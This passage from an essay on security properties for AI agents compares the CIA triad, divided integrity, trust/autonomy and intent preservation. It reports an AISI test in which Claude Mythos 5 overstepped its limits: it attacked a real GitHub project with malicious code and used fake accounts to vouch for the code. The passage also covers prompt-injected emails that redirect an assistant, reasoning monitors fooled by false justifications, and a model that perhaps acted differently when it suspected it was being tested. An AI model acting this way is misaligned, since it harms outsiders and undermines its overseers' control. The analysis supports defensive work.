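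The parts overlap, though. The thief's email breaks action integrity and trust integrity, and arguably goal integrity, although the assistant still treats the bill as genuine. Baek and colleagues allow several labels for one attack, so a firm that counted breaches by label could count the same email three times.

Raghavan and Schneier, in their essay on Schneier on Security, keep the triad but argue that nobody has solved integrity. They write that engineers addressed availability with replication and decentralisation, and confidentiality with authenticated encryption. They say agents need "semantic integrity", which means verifying both the data and how a system interprets it.

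Their emphasis on integrity fits the attacks on agents, where a leak or delay often follows a change in the agent's behaviour. But confidentiality is less settled than they suggest. Encryption can't stop an agent with permission to read a file from sending its contents to the wrong person, and Guo and colleagues found that agents often did this with no attacker involved. Calling these leaks failures of semantic integrity, because the agent misjudged what the recipient should know, would stretch integrity to cover nearly everything that can go wrong with an agent. The term would then be of little use to a firm.

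### Adding trust, autonomy or intent

*CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) adds trust and autonomy to the triad. Trust is justified confidence in an AI system's claims, even when someone is trying to manipulate the system. Autonomy is people's ability to keep their own judgement when they work with AI, not how independently the AI acts.

These properties make most sense as requirements for how a system deals with its users. For trust, the assistant could show the clerk where each account number came from. For autonomy, the payment screen could make her confirm a changed number before she releases the money. A firm that considered only whether its data was secret, correct and available might forget both.

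Aydin's evidence is a less convincing argument for new properties. In a study of 151 people, a three-minute lesson improved security-related decisions by 7.87 percentage points. The evidence also includes 12,180 trials on seven AI models, and in some of them, prompts that told a model to verify information increased its errors by as much as 135%. This is a good reason to test a defence on the model that will use it, but it doesn't show that trust and autonomy are separate from integrity.

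The risk scores should also be read with care, because Aydin rescales them so that the lowest-scoring weakness always gets 0 and the highest gets 10. Attacks that confused a model about its role had a median success rate of 21.7%, yet their risk score is 0 because the other six weaknesses scored higher. Under Aydin's illustrative thresholds, any remaining risk below 5 is low enough for ordinary use.

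Copty and colleagues add intent preservation, which requires everything an agent does to fit its written profile. Their strongest argument is that the same request can be right for one agent and wrong for another. A security agent may need to analyse a hostile instruction that a travel agent should ignore. The difference depends on what each agent is for, which the text of the request and the agent's permissions may not reveal.

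### Four test cases

The positions mostly agree when an attacker is involved, and disagree more when one isn't. In the table, "three properties" means the triad with the agent's behaviour included under integrity:

| Case | Three properties | Divided integrity | Intent preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes the assistant leak prices | Loss of integrity, then confidentiality | Loss of goal and trust integrity, then confidentiality | Drift caused by an attack |
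| The clerk gets the assistant to keep the books for her own business | Loss of integrity if the firm's policy forbids it | Loss of action integrity, perhaps goal integrity | Drift caused by abuse |
| The clerk asks for a holiday plan and gets one | Usually no breach | Usually no breach | Drift without an attack |
| An agent exceeds its limits on its own | Depends on whether integrity requires an attacker | Loss of action integrity | Drift without an attack |

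Trust and autonomy make little difference in these cases. They would matter more if the clerk relied on a false summary or stopped checking the drafts.

Everyone would call the injected email a security failure and want to prevent it, but they disagree over whether to name the redirection, the leak or both.

**The repurposed agent.** The clerk has a genuine login, so her case looks much like that of Bishop's embezzling accountant. Villa and colleagues' game covers it because the attacker chooses the user's prompt. It is less clear whether goal integrity covers it, because the clerk is one of the people whose instructions the assistant is supposed to follow. NIST's misuse enablement category would cover it if she got around technical restrictions on what the assistant may do.

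Copty and colleagues leave harmless requests out of their threat model, which describes the attackers they defend against. They still include such requests in their tests because a monitor has to distinguish them from attacks. A firm may well want its assistant to decline to plan holidays, for example to save money, but it would be a mistake to treat a clerk who asks for a holiday plan as an attacker.

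### An agent that attacked outsiders on its own

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve protected data. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. Across all the models in two such challenges, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts, according to its technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026).

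Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes the worst run. After the expected methods failed, the model found that a machine in the simulated network regularly contacted GitHub, and wrongly assumed that a stranger's project there was part of the test. It submitted malicious code to the project. When the maintainer refused it, the model created fake accounts to vouch for the code. The maintainer refused again, and the run ended when it ran out of time. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

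No outsider had redirected the model. According to Infobae, Anthropic concluded that the model also had no goals of its own and stayed focused on its assigned task throughout. However, it broke the limits on how it could pursue that task.

AISI's researchers then tested whether the model would have stopped if it had had evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They added this evidence to the model's summary of its earlier work and restarted the run from just before the model submitted the code, with simulated tools and no internet access.

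After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every observed run, even with 16 edits. With a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" added as well, it attacked in three of 25 runs. The developer or user would normally give such an order, so a note in the model's own summary may carry less weight.

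Anthropic's replays suggest that the timing of an intervention matters. Infobae reports that the model started the attack in 83% of runs, but in only 13% when it was first given an explicit warning about harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted evidence that the developers were real.

The problem isn't confined to Mythos 5, but its extent is uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would cause harm. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that three other models began the attack in only 0–13% of Anthropic's replays, though the two teams used different set-ups. Opus 5.5, the only model that never attacked in AISI's comparison,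 may have held back partly because it suspected its behaviour was being tested.

### Safety or security?

The July test was arguably both a safety failure and an attempted security breach. Lin and colleagues define AI safety as avoiding unintended harm, and AI security as resisting deliberate attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability. By these definitions, AISI had a safety failure, because nobody had attacked its agent. For the project's maintainer, the malicious code was an attempted attack on integrity. The three security properties describe the danger to the maintainer well but do little to explain why the agent attempted the attack.

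Villa and colleagues similarly call a failure a safety problem if no attacker has interfered with the system, but they think the triad can describe both safety and security failures. Baek and colleagues include an agent's deceptive or misaligned behaviour only when an attacker causes it, someone deliberately builds it in, or it is exploitable as a security failure. Their definition of action integrity doesn't mention an attacker, so the July test would still violate it.

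The distinction affects how people test a system. Lin and colleagues illustrate it with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum reveals accidental errors, but an attacker who changes the message can compute a new checksum. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a firm can estimate how often its assistant makes mistakes by running many ordinary tasks, but this won't show what happens when someone searches for the assistant's weaknesses. If the assistant breaks a rule once in 10,000 tasks, an attacker who learns what triggers the mistake may be able to cause it repeatedly.

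Some protections work in both cases. AISI argues in its summary that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Monitors that read a model's reasoning are less dependable. Mythos 5 often justified its attack with bad arguments, such as that the project must belong to an AI agent because it contained a file of instructions for Claude, though a person who uses an AI coding assistant might have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite Anthropic's analysis of its own, separate incident involving Mythos 5. Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour in that incident, because the model's false reasoning would have justified it.

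### Which disagreements matter in practice?

Whether a hijacked agent has lost "integrity", "goal integrity" or "intent preservation" is mostly a question of words. Under any of these names, the furniture maker would write the same rule about account numbers and test it with the same hostile emails. Other disagreements would change what the firm does:

- **What it specifies.** If integrity covers only data, the firm may never write down what its assistant is for. Intent preservation requires a profile with the assistant's purpose, tasks and limits.
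- **What it tests.** A firm that worries only about outsiders will test hostile emails. One that adopts Copty and colleagues' approach will also test staff who misuse the assistant and harmless requests outside its job. To catch a failure like the one in July, it also needs long, difficult tasks with no attacker.
- **How it rates an incident.** Microsoft and the US national database disagreed about whether EchoLeak affected integrity at all. Separate entries for the change in behaviour and the resulting leak would record both.
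- **Who has to fix it.** If a stranger redirects the assistant, the firm's security staff should investigate. If the clerk misuses it, the problem belongs to her manager. If the assistant exceeds its limits unprompted, its developer may have to change the model or the software around it.

Dividing integrity into four parts would probably help a large organisation where different teams manage an agent's memory, permissions and instructions. The furniture maker could get most of the benefit from the triad and a one-page profile.

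### Is intent too vague to be a security property?

A sceptic could object that nobody can test whether an agent has preserved its intent, because people rarely know exactly what they want until something goes wrong. Villa and colleagues' work supports part of this objection. They write that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose AI system. Their example is an assistant that describes the next meeting as the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless.

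The obvious reply is that the older properties have the same problem. Without a policy on who may read a file, nobody can tell whether copying it breaches confidentiality, and a policy can still leave some cases undecided, as Bishop's homework rule did. A written profile provides a standard for judging intent, as a policy does for confidentiality. Copty and colleagues' tests, in which the profile helped a model sort requests, support this reply.

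That result doesn't fully answer the objection, because the tests kept only samples with a clear label, which left out the vaguest cases. Many of the remaining samples were difficult, with conflicting instructions or false claims of authority, but each was supposed to have one right answer. The tests therefore show that a model can apply clear limits to difficult requests, but they didn't measure how often two managers at the same firm would agree about a request that the profile doesn't clearly cover.

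Some parts of intent are also vaguer than others. Ordinary code can enforce the rule that payments go only to accounts in the register. A language model can judge, with some mistakes, whether planning a holiday is part of an invoice assistant's job. But if the profile's only instruction is to "keep suppliers happy", two honest people could disagree about whether the assistant should pay a bill early, and a monitor would have no right answer to check against. The finance manager would have to decide and add the decision to the profile.
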